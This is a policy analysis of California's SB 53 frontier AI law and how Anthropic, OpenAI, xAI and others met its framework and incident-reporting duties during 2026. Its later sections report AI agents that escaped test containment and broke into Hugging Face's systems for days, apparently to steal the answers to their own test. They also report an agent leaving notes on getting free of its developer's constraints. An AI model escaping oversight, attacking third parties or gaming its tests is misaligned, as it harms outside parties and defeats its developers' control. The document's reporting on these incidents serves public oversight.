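A coalition of more than 20 technology and youth safety groups told Newsom that early action could prevent a repeat of the harm children had suffered from a decade of unregulated social media. The comparison supports acting early, but SB 53 would do little about that kind of harm. Its framework and incident rules concern mass casualties, billion-dollar losses and models that escape control, not a chatbot's effect on a teenager's mental health.

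### Critics who wanted a stronger law

Some of the bill's supporters were disappointed by the final version. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had backed an early draft, told San Francisco Public Press that if this was the only AI safety law California ever signed, "it's nowhere near good enough". In September the committee still listed her group as a supporter, along with the Signals Network, which represents technology whistleblowers and also regretted the changes.

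Critics complained that the bill had dropped independent audits, even though the Working Group had emphasised outside verification, and that it created no new liability for harm. SB 1047 would have penalised developers whose models killed people or damaged property. SB 53 penalises them only for breaking its disclosure duties or their own frameworks, so a developer that complied with both would owe nothing under the Act if its model caused a disaster. San Francisco Public Press calculated that a $1 million fine for an event that killed 50 people came to $20,000 a life. The comparison is misleading, because the fine punishes the broken rule and leaves victims free to sue under other laws. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, thought even a low fine was worth having because without one companies would have "absolutely no reason to comply".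 She was more worried that developers need not report stolen model weights until someone is hurt, calling such a theft "a huge, huge red flag".

The critics focused most on whistleblowers. San Francisco Public Press compared the law with other rules and proposals. The table's first row follows the bill's text, and the other rows follow the newspaper's summary.

| Law or proposal | Who has protection | What they can report |
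|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act |
| Federal laws on aviation, motor vehicles and railways | Any employee or contractor | Any safety hazard or breach of law |
| California's health care law | Employees, medical workers, contractors and patients | Any suspected unsafe care or condition |
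| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Employees, contractors, advisers and board members | Any risk of serious harm |
| The Working Group's recommendation | Employees and contractors | Any safety risk |

SB 53 protects the narrowest group of workers and the narrowest range of reports. The Act doesn't protect an engineer outside the safety team who notices that the company has skipped a promised test, though California's general whistleblower statute might. The Institute for Law & AI's analysis implies that neither law protects a contractor hired to attack a model and find its weaknesses. The Act protects safety staff only when they report violations of the Act or dangers on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Because its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful federal activity, a worker who fears an accident in a military project may also lack protection.

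The newspaper overstated the law's limits when it reported that employees are generally protected only after harm has occurred. Rosenberg said a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" and proof that a disaster would follow, but the bill requires "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose the danger, not proof. An employee who reports that the company has broken the Act needs no evidence of harm. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or other harm, but that definition determines which employees are covered and what developers must report, not what employees may disclose. Wiener's answer, that protection would apply "before or after" harm, was closer to the text.

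Wiener also exaggerated when he called it new to protect reports about practices that may be legal, since federal transport laws and California's health care law already did so. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) credited the law with requiring a secure channel for concerns, protecting reports made inside the company and making employers post notices of workers' rights. It is also unclear whether the law would stop a company from threatening to take away employees' shares. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate committee in 2024 that departing staff could lose all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. SB 53 has no rule against such forfeitures, so a court would have to decide whether they count as retaliation.

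Sunny Gandhi, Encode's vice president of political affairs, defended the narrower whistleblower rules. He said that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about trade secrets and bad publicity, and that protecting too many people might lead more of them to use the protection unfairly. He did not want companies to be "dragged in public or in private". This is a weak argument for excluding contractors, because the Act doesn't protect someone who takes documents to a newspaper. It protects disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, and reports to the Attorney General are exempt from public records requests.

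The better defence of the concessions is that a weaker bill could become law. Transformer described SB 53 as a "watered-down bill" meant to carry out the Working Group's advice "without spooking industry critics", and Governor Newsom had already vetoed a stronger one. The stricter July version had passed its committee unopposed, so the legislature was not the obstacle, but the governor's approval was less certain. Nobody has published evidence that he would have vetoed the July version, so it is impossible to tell which concessions were necessary. Wiener's staff refused to say who had asked for particular changes, and Wiener said he couldn't recall many details.

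At an event on 10 November 2025, shortly after he announced a run for Congress, Wiener said he had no plans to update SB 53, which makes it harder to defend the law as a modest first step toward a stronger one.

### Newsom's reasons for signing

In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), Newsom gave three main reasons for signing the bill. The Working Group's report had provided "a roadmap to regulate frontier AI prudently and proactively". The bill would help the state monitor and respond to critical safety incidents. And without a national AI policy, California could offer a "blueprint" for other governments. He had asked for evidence when he vetoed SB 1047 and could now say he had it. The Working Group's leaders were more restrained, saying in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California,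 2025) that the law "moves us towards" their principles.

Newsom did not repeat his main objection of 2024, that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Like SB 1047, SB 53 uses a computing threshold and does not take into account whether a system is used in a high-risk setting. He may have dropped the objection because the Working Group had accepted such thresholds as imperfect but necessary, or because a mistake in the threshold matters less when a law requires disclosure than when it can forbid a release. But published safety plans may also falsely reassure people, particularly if nobody checks them.

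The governor's announcement was as much about the economy as about safety. It said California was home to 32 of the top 50 AI companies and that the Bay Area received more than half of the world's venture capital for AI and machine learning startups in 2024. "This legislation strikes that balance," Newsom said of protecting communities while letting the industry thrive. Anthropic's public support made that claim easier to believe, as did the absence of open opposition from its largest rivals.

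Newsom also supported harmonisation, as Lehane had urged, but on stricter terms. He wrote that if Washington adopted standards that "maintain or exceed the protections in this bill", California should act to spare businesses duplicate or conflicting requirements. He asked the legislature to watch for such standards and to keep "the high bar established by SB 53". Companies would therefore need a federal rule at least as protective as California's, and could not exempt themselves by signing an agreement.

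Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025) reported on the day of the signing that the Trump administration and leading Republicans had been calling for a pause on state AI laws. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order directing the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI rules and threatening to withhold broadband funding from states that did not comply.

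## Anthropic's separate compliance framework and its rewritten scaling policy

On 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a voluntary policy. The RSP already dealt at least partly with all ten matters that the law requires a frontier AI framework to describe, so Anthropic could have met the law's main duty by making a few additions to it. Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

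Within ten weeks of this choice, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the RSP and dropped its central promise to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. SB 53's rules on changing a framework did not apply because the RSP was not the company's legal framework.

### What the FCF covers

According to Anthropic's announcement, the FCF covers how the company assesses and reduces the risks of cyberattacks, of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and of sabotage or loss of control by an AI system. The company sorts model capabilities in each area into tiers and explains how it approaches mitigation, protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. These subjects closely follow SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and fill two gaps in version 2.2 of the RSP, on cyberattacks and on models that subvert their operators.

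The FCF is vaguer about security than the policy it partly replaced. In version 2.2 of that policy, Anthropic said it expected its audits to include independent checks of its threat models, sampling to see whether its controls worked, and regular attacks by "industry-renowned" testers. These were only expectations, but an outsider could have compared them with the audits that took place. In the FCF, Anthropic lists methods such as penetration tests (simulated break-ins) and incident exercises, but almost any outside review would satisfy its statement that its security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed."

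Anthropic has since revised the FCF at least three times. Zhu, who reproduces its changelog, dates version 1.1 to 2 March 2026, version 1.2 to 8 June and version 2 to 24 July. In March the company revised its tiers in every category and added early-stage tiers for harmful manipulation. Manipulation is a risk under the EU's Code of Practice, though not a catastrophic risk under SB 53, and Anthropic had described the FCF as its compliance document for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements".

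The July revision changed the tier for automated research and development, the point at which AI systems greatly speed up the creation of better AI systems. Anthropic made the change to match version 3.4 of the RSP, which had taken effect 16 days earlier. Under the February RSP, a model reached this threshold if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the threshold is reached if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

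Doubling the pace still means making two years' progress in one, so if progress is normally 9-fold a year, the doubled rate is 81-fold. The rate must be double both what Anthropic would have expected and the fastest it has seen without much help from AI over at least three generations of models.

It is unclear whether this test is looser. The first route is new, but the second replaces a fixed baseline with one that can rise, and adds a question about causes, which Anthropic itself will answer. Either way, the company first changed a voluntary policy, which no law required it to justify, and then changed its legal framework to match.

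The FCF is also awkward to read. In early January 2026 one reader complained that Anthropic's compliance portal offered no easy way to download the document or copy its text, and that the pages seemed to be images. The reader asked Claude to find the underlying file and posted a link to it. Pages of images probably meet SB 53's requirement that developers publish their frameworks "clearly and conspicuously", but they make versions harder to compare.

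By the time Zhu collected the documents, Anthropic had also removed the first three versions from the portal. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* argues that the law's annual updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports create "a continuous feedback loop rather than a one-time compliance moment". Anthropic is updating its framework much more often than once a year, but the public can take part in that loop only if it can see what changed, and Anthropic now offers only its own brief descriptions of the changes.

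### What happened to the promise to pause

Anthropic previously described the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its protections kept the risk acceptable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund conclude that this commitment implied a pause if the protections were not ready. In version 3.0, Anthropic removed that language, its promise to delete a model's weights if it could not secure them, and its rule that a fourfold rise in effective compute would trigger a full round of tests.

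Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaces the old scheme with a table of four thresholds and two sets of mitigations for each. The first set is what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do. The second is a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it will promote but "cannot commit to following" alone.

The difference is largest at the threshold for automated research. Anthropic recommends that a developer whose models reach it make a strong argument that using or stealing the model won't make anyone, including people working for the most capable states, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security near level 4 on a scale from RAND, a research organisation. That level is meant to stop theft by state-level attackers. Anthropic's own plan at this threshold is a list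 of projects. The company will fund "moonshot" security research, keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, examine its models for dangerous tendencies, and publish what it finds. Under version 2.2, it had promised at least ASL-4 security for models that dramatically sped up AI progress.

Williams and Freund list several other reductions. The policy no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons. It also omits cyber capability, which Anthropic had listed only as something to investigate. Anthropic also removed its threshold for a model that could do an entry-level researcher's job, along with the written safety case it required at that threshold. But it did not lower any protection already in place. It promised to maintain its ASL-3 measures against chemical and biological misuse, and to make a significant effort to match a competitor's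 better protections if the cost is comparable.

A limited form of the pause remains in an appendix. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed to make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. That promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so it would not apply in a close race.

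The company added two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. These are not hard commitments, but Anthropic will publicly grade its progress towards them. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, explain how dangerous the company thinks its models are and why it decided to continue. They cover every publicly deployed model and any internal-only model that poses significant extra risk, including any that does large-scale research without human involvement. If Anthropic justifies continuing partly by comparing its models with competitors', its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Outside review is required only if a model is highly capable and the company significantly redacts the public text.

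Williams and Freund think the contents of the Risk Reports are broadly similar to those of the confidential summaries that SB 53 requires developers to send to the state. If so, Anthropic chose to publish much of what it could have sent only to the state.

### The argument about acting alone

Anthropic's main reason for the change was the argument behind its old exception for competitors, which it now called a collective action problem. Anthropic argues in the policy that if one company stopped to improve its safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that one executive told *Time* it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

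In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic added two more specific problems. One was that it had become hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The other problem was that, although ASL-3 had proved feasible, protection against the most capable states might be impossible for one company. RAND had written that the highest security level it had defined was "currently not possible".

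Holden Karnofsky, who helped invent such policies in 2023 and led the rewrite of Anthropic's, gave a franker account in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no way to secure the models in that time without a pause, possibly of several years, or something equivalent. Staff preparing for ASL-4 could gamble on ambitious projects that would probably waste effort, or make ordinary improvements and hope the deadline would not arrive soon. He also thought the prospect of this deadline was distorting the company's judgement of its own risks. Williams and Freund similarly argue that a company has a reason not to declare a threshold crossed if doing so would require it to pause.

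Karnofsky disagreed with parts of the official explanation. He did not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, and he wrote that the poor prospects for regulation had long been known and had not prompted the change. He mainly wanted to correct design mistakes. He also conceded that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

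The dispute is largely about what a pause by Anthropic alone would achieve. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would credibly signal that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and that it might have prompted governments and other companies to act. A Risk Report that admits to unacceptable risk while defending a release will not prompt the same reaction. Karnofsky replies that a company in the "grey zone", unable to show either that its model is safe or that it is dangerous, would seem to be crying wolf. His argument is strong given the evidence Anthropic had in February 2026, but it is a weaker reason for removing the promise altogether, because clearer evidence might arrive later. He accepts that a unilateral pause might one day be the best option, but Anthropic no longer has a public rule that would make refusing one embarrassing.

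The blogger thezvi was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would release a model whenever it found its own arguments reasonable. That is largely accurate for future models. But thezvi credits the old policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks, an idea that legislators then put into SB 53.

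Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive. They preferred Anthropic's choice to drop its promise, explain why and add other measures over two alternatives. It could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exception when the time came, which would have given it a motive to understate how much risk it was adding. They still thought the company had made too few firm commitments. It could, for example, have promised a minimum level of staffing for its Roadmap, or required its board to approve the release of any model above a certain level. Such promises would be a small burden and would not depend on competitors, so the collective action argument doesn't explain why Anthropic didn't make them.

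They also feared that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. The evidence since then is mixed. Six weeks later, Meta changed its rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Ten days after that, Google DeepMind revised its framework and strengthened more of its existing commitments than it weakened. Neither case shows that Anthropic influenced the company's decision.

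They added that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for it. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal was partly an answer. In it, the company asked Congress not to override state laws unless the federal rules on catastrophic risk were at least as strong as the strictest measures Anthropic was proposing.

### Two documents for two kinds of catastrophe

Anthropic says it keeps the RSP separate from the FCF so that the RSP can concentrate on its most important measures instead of growing to cover "every obligation we face". In a footnote to version 3.4, Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It deals with laws that define the term by specific thresholds, such as SB 53, "in separate compliance frameworks". A poison gas attack that killed 60 people could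 count as a catastrophe under SB 53 but would be far too small for the RSP's definition.

| | SB 53 | FCF, version 2 | RSP, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding on large frontier developers | Breach can bring a fine of up to $1 million | Voluntary, though false statements about it can be illegal |
| Size of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Written to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements | Existential threats and similar harms |
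| Risks | Weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes, loss of control | Weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage and loss of control, manipulation | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research |
| Thresholds | The developer chooses and describes them | Tiers in each risk category | Four, with company plans and industry recommendations |
| Changes | Publish and justify material changes within 30 days | Changelog with justifications within 30 days | No legal deadline; Anthropic has published a marked-up copy of each change since version 3.0 |

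The difference in scale is a good reason for having two documents. Anthropic may also have wanted to limit the number of promises that could lead to a fine, though it has not said so. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that he had been pushing for the new RSP for about a year, so he was already doing this when the company endorsed SB 53 and when it published the FCF. Anthropic therefore probably knew in December that the promise to pause might not last. Separating the documents made the promise easier to drop, but this doesn't prove that Anthropic separated them for that reason.

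### Could Anthropic abandon its commitments quietly?

When Anthropic introduced the FCF, it said that under SB 53, companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later", even if models became more capable or competition grew fiercer. The claim referred to transparency practices, such as publishing a framework and system cards, which Anthropic has kept and added to. But most readers would care more about the promises inside the frameworks, and 67 days after introducing the FCF, Anthropic gave up the best known of them, citing competition.

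Anthropic published its reasons on the same day as the new policy, and a long essay by Karnofsky appeared alongside them. The individual changes were harder to follow. Anthropic had published a redline, a copy with every edit marked, for its previous revision and has done so for every revision since, but it did not publish one for this revision, the largest. Zhu counted 86 material changes. Of the 60 that affected existing commitments, 56 weakened, removed or relocated them. The company's explanation clearly identified 28 of the 86 changes, named only the general subject of another 31 and did not mention the remaining 27.

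Anthropic did not announce that it had dropped a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that it had moved the security audits into the FCF in the weaker form described above. Changes like these matter much less than the end of the pause, which the company explained at length, and an outsider would be unlikely to notice them without comparing the two texts line by line.

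If Anthropic had filed version 2.2 as its legal framework, SB 53 would have required it to publish the new version and a justification by 26 March 2026. It published both on 24 February, so it would have met the deadline. The 30-day rule would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, or required it to disclose the 27 changes it did not mention.

Filing the RSP would still have made some difference. From 1 January until the rewrite, the Attorney General could have sought a fine if Anthropic had broken its promise to pause. The rewritten RSP would also have had to satisfy the law on its own. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, so Anthropic would have found it hard to remove them.

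The duty to justify material changes might have been more useful in an earlier case, when Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company's version history page did not explicitly highlight the change, although a redline linked from the page contained some discussion of it. The duty would at least have given critics grounds to demand a reason.

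The FCF is a better test of Anthropic's claim, because the law does apply to it. According to the changelog for version 1.1, Anthropic revised the tiers in all four categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". The changelog doesn't show whether the tiers became stricter or looser, and version 1 is no longer on the portal, so readers can't find out from Anthropic's own pages. The revisions may all have been improvements, and copies of version 1 exist elsewhere, but a company could weaken a legally binding commitment in this way without the public learning much about it.

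There is little evidence across companies that the law has made them more forthcoming. Zhu compared revisions of safety frameworks before and after 1 January 2026. Companies failed to fully identify 60% of the material changes in the three earlier revisions and 67% in the five later ones. Eight revisions are too few to show any effect, and one of the later five was Anthropic's RSP, which the law did not cover.

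### How other developers met the duty

On 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI (2026), like Anthropic, published a separate compliance document. Its Frontier Governance Framework explains how OpenAI's practices fit California's law and the EU code, and covers the same four areas as Anthropic's FCF: cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI described its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". The new document contains the parts relevant to specific legal duties. Before May, the Preparedness Framework was the only standing policy of this kind that OpenAI had published, and its wording led to one of the first disputes under the law.

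Zhu found no separate compliance document from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, so these companies were apparently relying on their main frameworks.

| Developer | Framework on 1 January 2026 | Later change | How the company explained the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Added a Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May | Short announcement |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | Version 3.1, 17 April | Itemised list |
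| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, version 1.1 | Rewritten as the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, 7 April | Itemised list |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, two days old | Revised, 30 June | None that Zhu could find |

Using one document makes a company's whole safety policy enforceable, but it also gives the company more reason to promise little. With two documents, a company can promise more in the voluntary one, but nobody outside the company can enforce the extra promises. Which arrangement is better depends on how companies would have written a single document, and the examples so far are mixed.

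Apart from redlines, Google DeepMind's account of its April revision was the most complete that Zhu examined. It left out only three of the 27 material changes entirely, but it did not fully identify any of the six that weakened a commitment. Meta added 57 commitments and stated plainly in its changelog that it had replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations". The change is smaller than it sounds, because Meta still promises not to release a high-risk model externally unless it has strong evidence that its mitigations reduce the risk to a moderate level.

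Microsoft's case shows how a legal minimum can lead a company to lower its own standard. Microsoft used to promise a discussion every six months of how to improve its framework. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, and its changelog gave the reason as "to align with regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the EU code both require a review at least once a year, but neither prevents a company from doing it more often.

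The most doubtful case under SB 53 is xAI's. On 30 December 2025 the company changed the name of its Risk Management Framework to almost exactly the law's term and made few material changes. Its next revision, on 30 June 2026, made 44 material changes, 24 of which weakened, removed or relocated existing commitments. xAI had previously required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether a model lies, before it would deploy a system. This was a low standard, but anyone could check it. The new text replaces it with a general promise to judge whether each risk is acceptable, with a margin of safety.

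Replacing a numerical limit with a general judgement should count as a material change under almost any definition. xAI therefore had until 30 July to publish a justification. Zhu, who was still coding the documents in September, found no changelog, announcement or statement. Unless xAI explained itself somewhere Zhu did not find, it appears to have broken the 30-day rule. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* cites failure to publish or update a framework as an example of a violation for which the Attorney General could seek a fine.

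## Tests of the law in 2026: framework wording, incident definition and compute threshold

If xAI did miss its 30-day deadline, the breach is easy to describe because a required document doesn't exist. The better-known disputes of 2026 are harder to settle. The earliest began about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating its own framework.

### OpenAI's framework and GPT-5.3-Codex

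OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The rating meant that OpenAI thought the model might enable significant harm through hacking, especially if automated or used at scale. The Midas Project, a group that had supported SB 53, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level.

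The disputed safeguards protect against the model deceiving its operators, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. As described in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI's framework and the model's system card differ on when these safeguards are required.

| | Preparedness Framework | GPT-5.3-Codex system card |
|---|---|---|
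| Condition for the safeguards | A high rating for cybersecurity | A high rating for cybersecurity "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |
| OpenAI's finding on GPT-5.3-Codex | High | High, but without long-range autonomy |
| Safeguards due at release | Yes | No |

OpenAI rejected the reading in the middle column, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the system card clarified what the company had meant. Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that, from the documents he had read, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

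If the framework contained no condition about autonomy, OpenAI changed its rule in the system card. SB 53 allows such changes but requires developers to publish them within 30 days, and a passage in one model's system card probably doesn't meet that requirement. If OpenAI had edited the framework on the day of the release and explained the edit within a month, the Midas Project would have had a much weaker legal complaint. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

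If a court found the wording ambiguous, it would have to decide whose reading counts, and the Act has no rule for that. The Act's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would not help OpenAI, because it applies only to the ban on false statements. An honest misreading does not excuse a developer that breaks its own framework, although the fine depends on the severity of the violation. OpenAI published its reading with the model rather than after the complaint, which counts in its favour. But if a company can resolve every ambiguity for itself, it gains from writing a vague framework.

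Even on OpenAI's reading, the release complied with the framework only if the model lacked long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. A spokesperson said the model "did not demonstrate" this ability in proxy evaluations and that the company's experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that the company's previous, less advanced model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

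Under Anthropic's policy at the time, a model counted as over the threshold if there was this kind of doubt about it. OpenAI considered the lack of proof enough to go ahead. SB 53 allows either approach, so the state could object to OpenAI's approach only if the company had promised something stricter.

A representative of the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. By early December the office had announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex.

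The Midas Project made a second allegation in September, which should be easier to check because it concerns whether OpenAI published a document, not what it meant by a phrase. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the group's claim that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its Astra models. The law also requires large developers to summarise their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a frontier model, so a missing assessment could violate both the framework and the law's reporting rule.

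The Codex dispute shows the problem with letting companies decide how precise their frameworks should be. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. The state has not issued a standard for that detail. If companies had been required to state in full, in the framework itself, what triggers each safeguard, most of this dispute would have been settled before the release.

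### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious incident of the law's first year began during a safety test in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from pursuing dangerous cyber activity. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they got online and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models.

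According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents acting together. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and 14 other states wrote to Altman that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their own test. OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI.

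OpenAI itself disclosed the incident. Politico reported that it fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The incident almost certainly does not qualify as three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of critical safety incident | What happened in July | What was missing |
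|---|---|---|
| Access to, or theft of, a frontier model's weights that causes death or injury | A break-in at a company that stores many developers' models | Death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | A cyberattack without human supervision, by models that had evaded their developer's control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
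| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control for days without knowing | Death or injury |
| Deception of the developer to get round its controls, showing materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents escaped from a test environment and went unnoticed | Arguably nothing |

The conduct closely matches the Act's definition of catastrophic risk, which lists both unsupervised cyberattacks and a model evading its developer. But the definition covers only risks of mass casualties or enormous losses, and such a risk hasn't materialised until something on that scale happens. Because the Act sets no minimum for "harm", one could argue that it requires a report of any harm from such a risk, however small, but that reading is strained.

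The rule on loss of control might have covered the break-in under the July 2025 text, which included loss of control that caused loss of property. Whether the break-in damaged property is debatable, but the Act counts intangible property, so a company whose systems were broken into has a fair claim. Legislators removed that claim in September 2025 by amending the rule to require death or injury.

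Whether the agents engaged in deception is the hardest question to settle. Leaving a sealed test environment isn't deception in itself, but deception would be easier to establish if the agents hid their actions from the staff who were supposed to watch them, or meant to pass off stolen answers as their own work. The attorneys general also cited press reports that an agent had earlier left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to get free of OpenAI's internal constraints.

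The Act excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, but OpenAI designed this test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply. OpenAI could argue that a hacking test without safeguards encourages a model to attack whatever contains it. The developer is the first to judge whether the episode showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". Agents that can attack a real company for days without their owner noticing seem to meet that description, but the Act does not say how to measure the increase.

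OpenAI could therefore defend a decision not to report, but reporting would have been the safer course, because a report takes little work. OpenAI may have sent one without the public knowing. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page invites developers to submit reports confidentially, and CalMatters (2025) noted before the law took effect that the public can't obtain them through records requests. Hugging Face could also have filed a report as a member of the public.

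SB 53 did not require the break-in to be reported, mainly because nobody was hurt. Press coverage often gave the reason that the models were still under test, which is only partly right. The law applies to a frontier model from the time it exists, and every incident report must state whether the incident involved internal use.

Testing affects whether a developer discovers an incident, and the 15-day reporting deadline starts when it does. The Act sets no minimum standard of monitoring. A large developer must only describe in its framework how it identifies incidents, so a company that monitors its models poorly will discover fewer incidents and have fewer to report. The state's complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources.

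OpenAI would still have violated SB 53 if its framework promised particular containment or monitoring for its own tests and the company failed to provide it, whether or not anyone was injured.

### OpenAI's request and the Legislature's response

In a letter dated 3 August, the attorneys general of the 15 states warned that OpenAI might have violated existing consumer protection and data privacy statutes. California did not sign it. The letter told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records and to protect whistleblowers, and asked it to stop testing advanced hacking until it could show that it did so safely. This was a demand and not a court order, but it asked for more than SB 53 requires, since the Act does not prohibit dangerous tests.

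Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported that Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, had reached the open internet and attacked other organisations. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it listed reports of critical safety incidents among the things the bill would achieve. Less than a year later, by Politico's reading, the reporting rule did not cover Anthropic's own loss-of-control incidents, and the public learned of them because the company chose to disclose them. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose such attacks.

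On 21 August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, a year after it had asked to be treated as compliant on the basis of other agreements. It wanted developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. It defined an incident narrowly, as conduct that could both "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

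This definition would cover the Hugging Face break-in, but not a model that disabled its developer's monitoring without leaving the company's network, or one that shut down an outside service without reaching confidential data. The disabled monitoring is arguably the more important warning of the two, because the developer could still act before anyone outside the company was harmed. A better amendment would keep OpenAI's proposed duty to monitor and also require a report when a model escapes containment, whatever it does next.

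Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, that the rules OpenAI requested could create a "moat" around established companies by raising costs for small developers, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary. OpenAI had said that its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". How far Kimura is right depends on which companies the rules would cover. If they applied only above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, startups would be exempt and the burden would fall on rivals about as able to pay as OpenAI.

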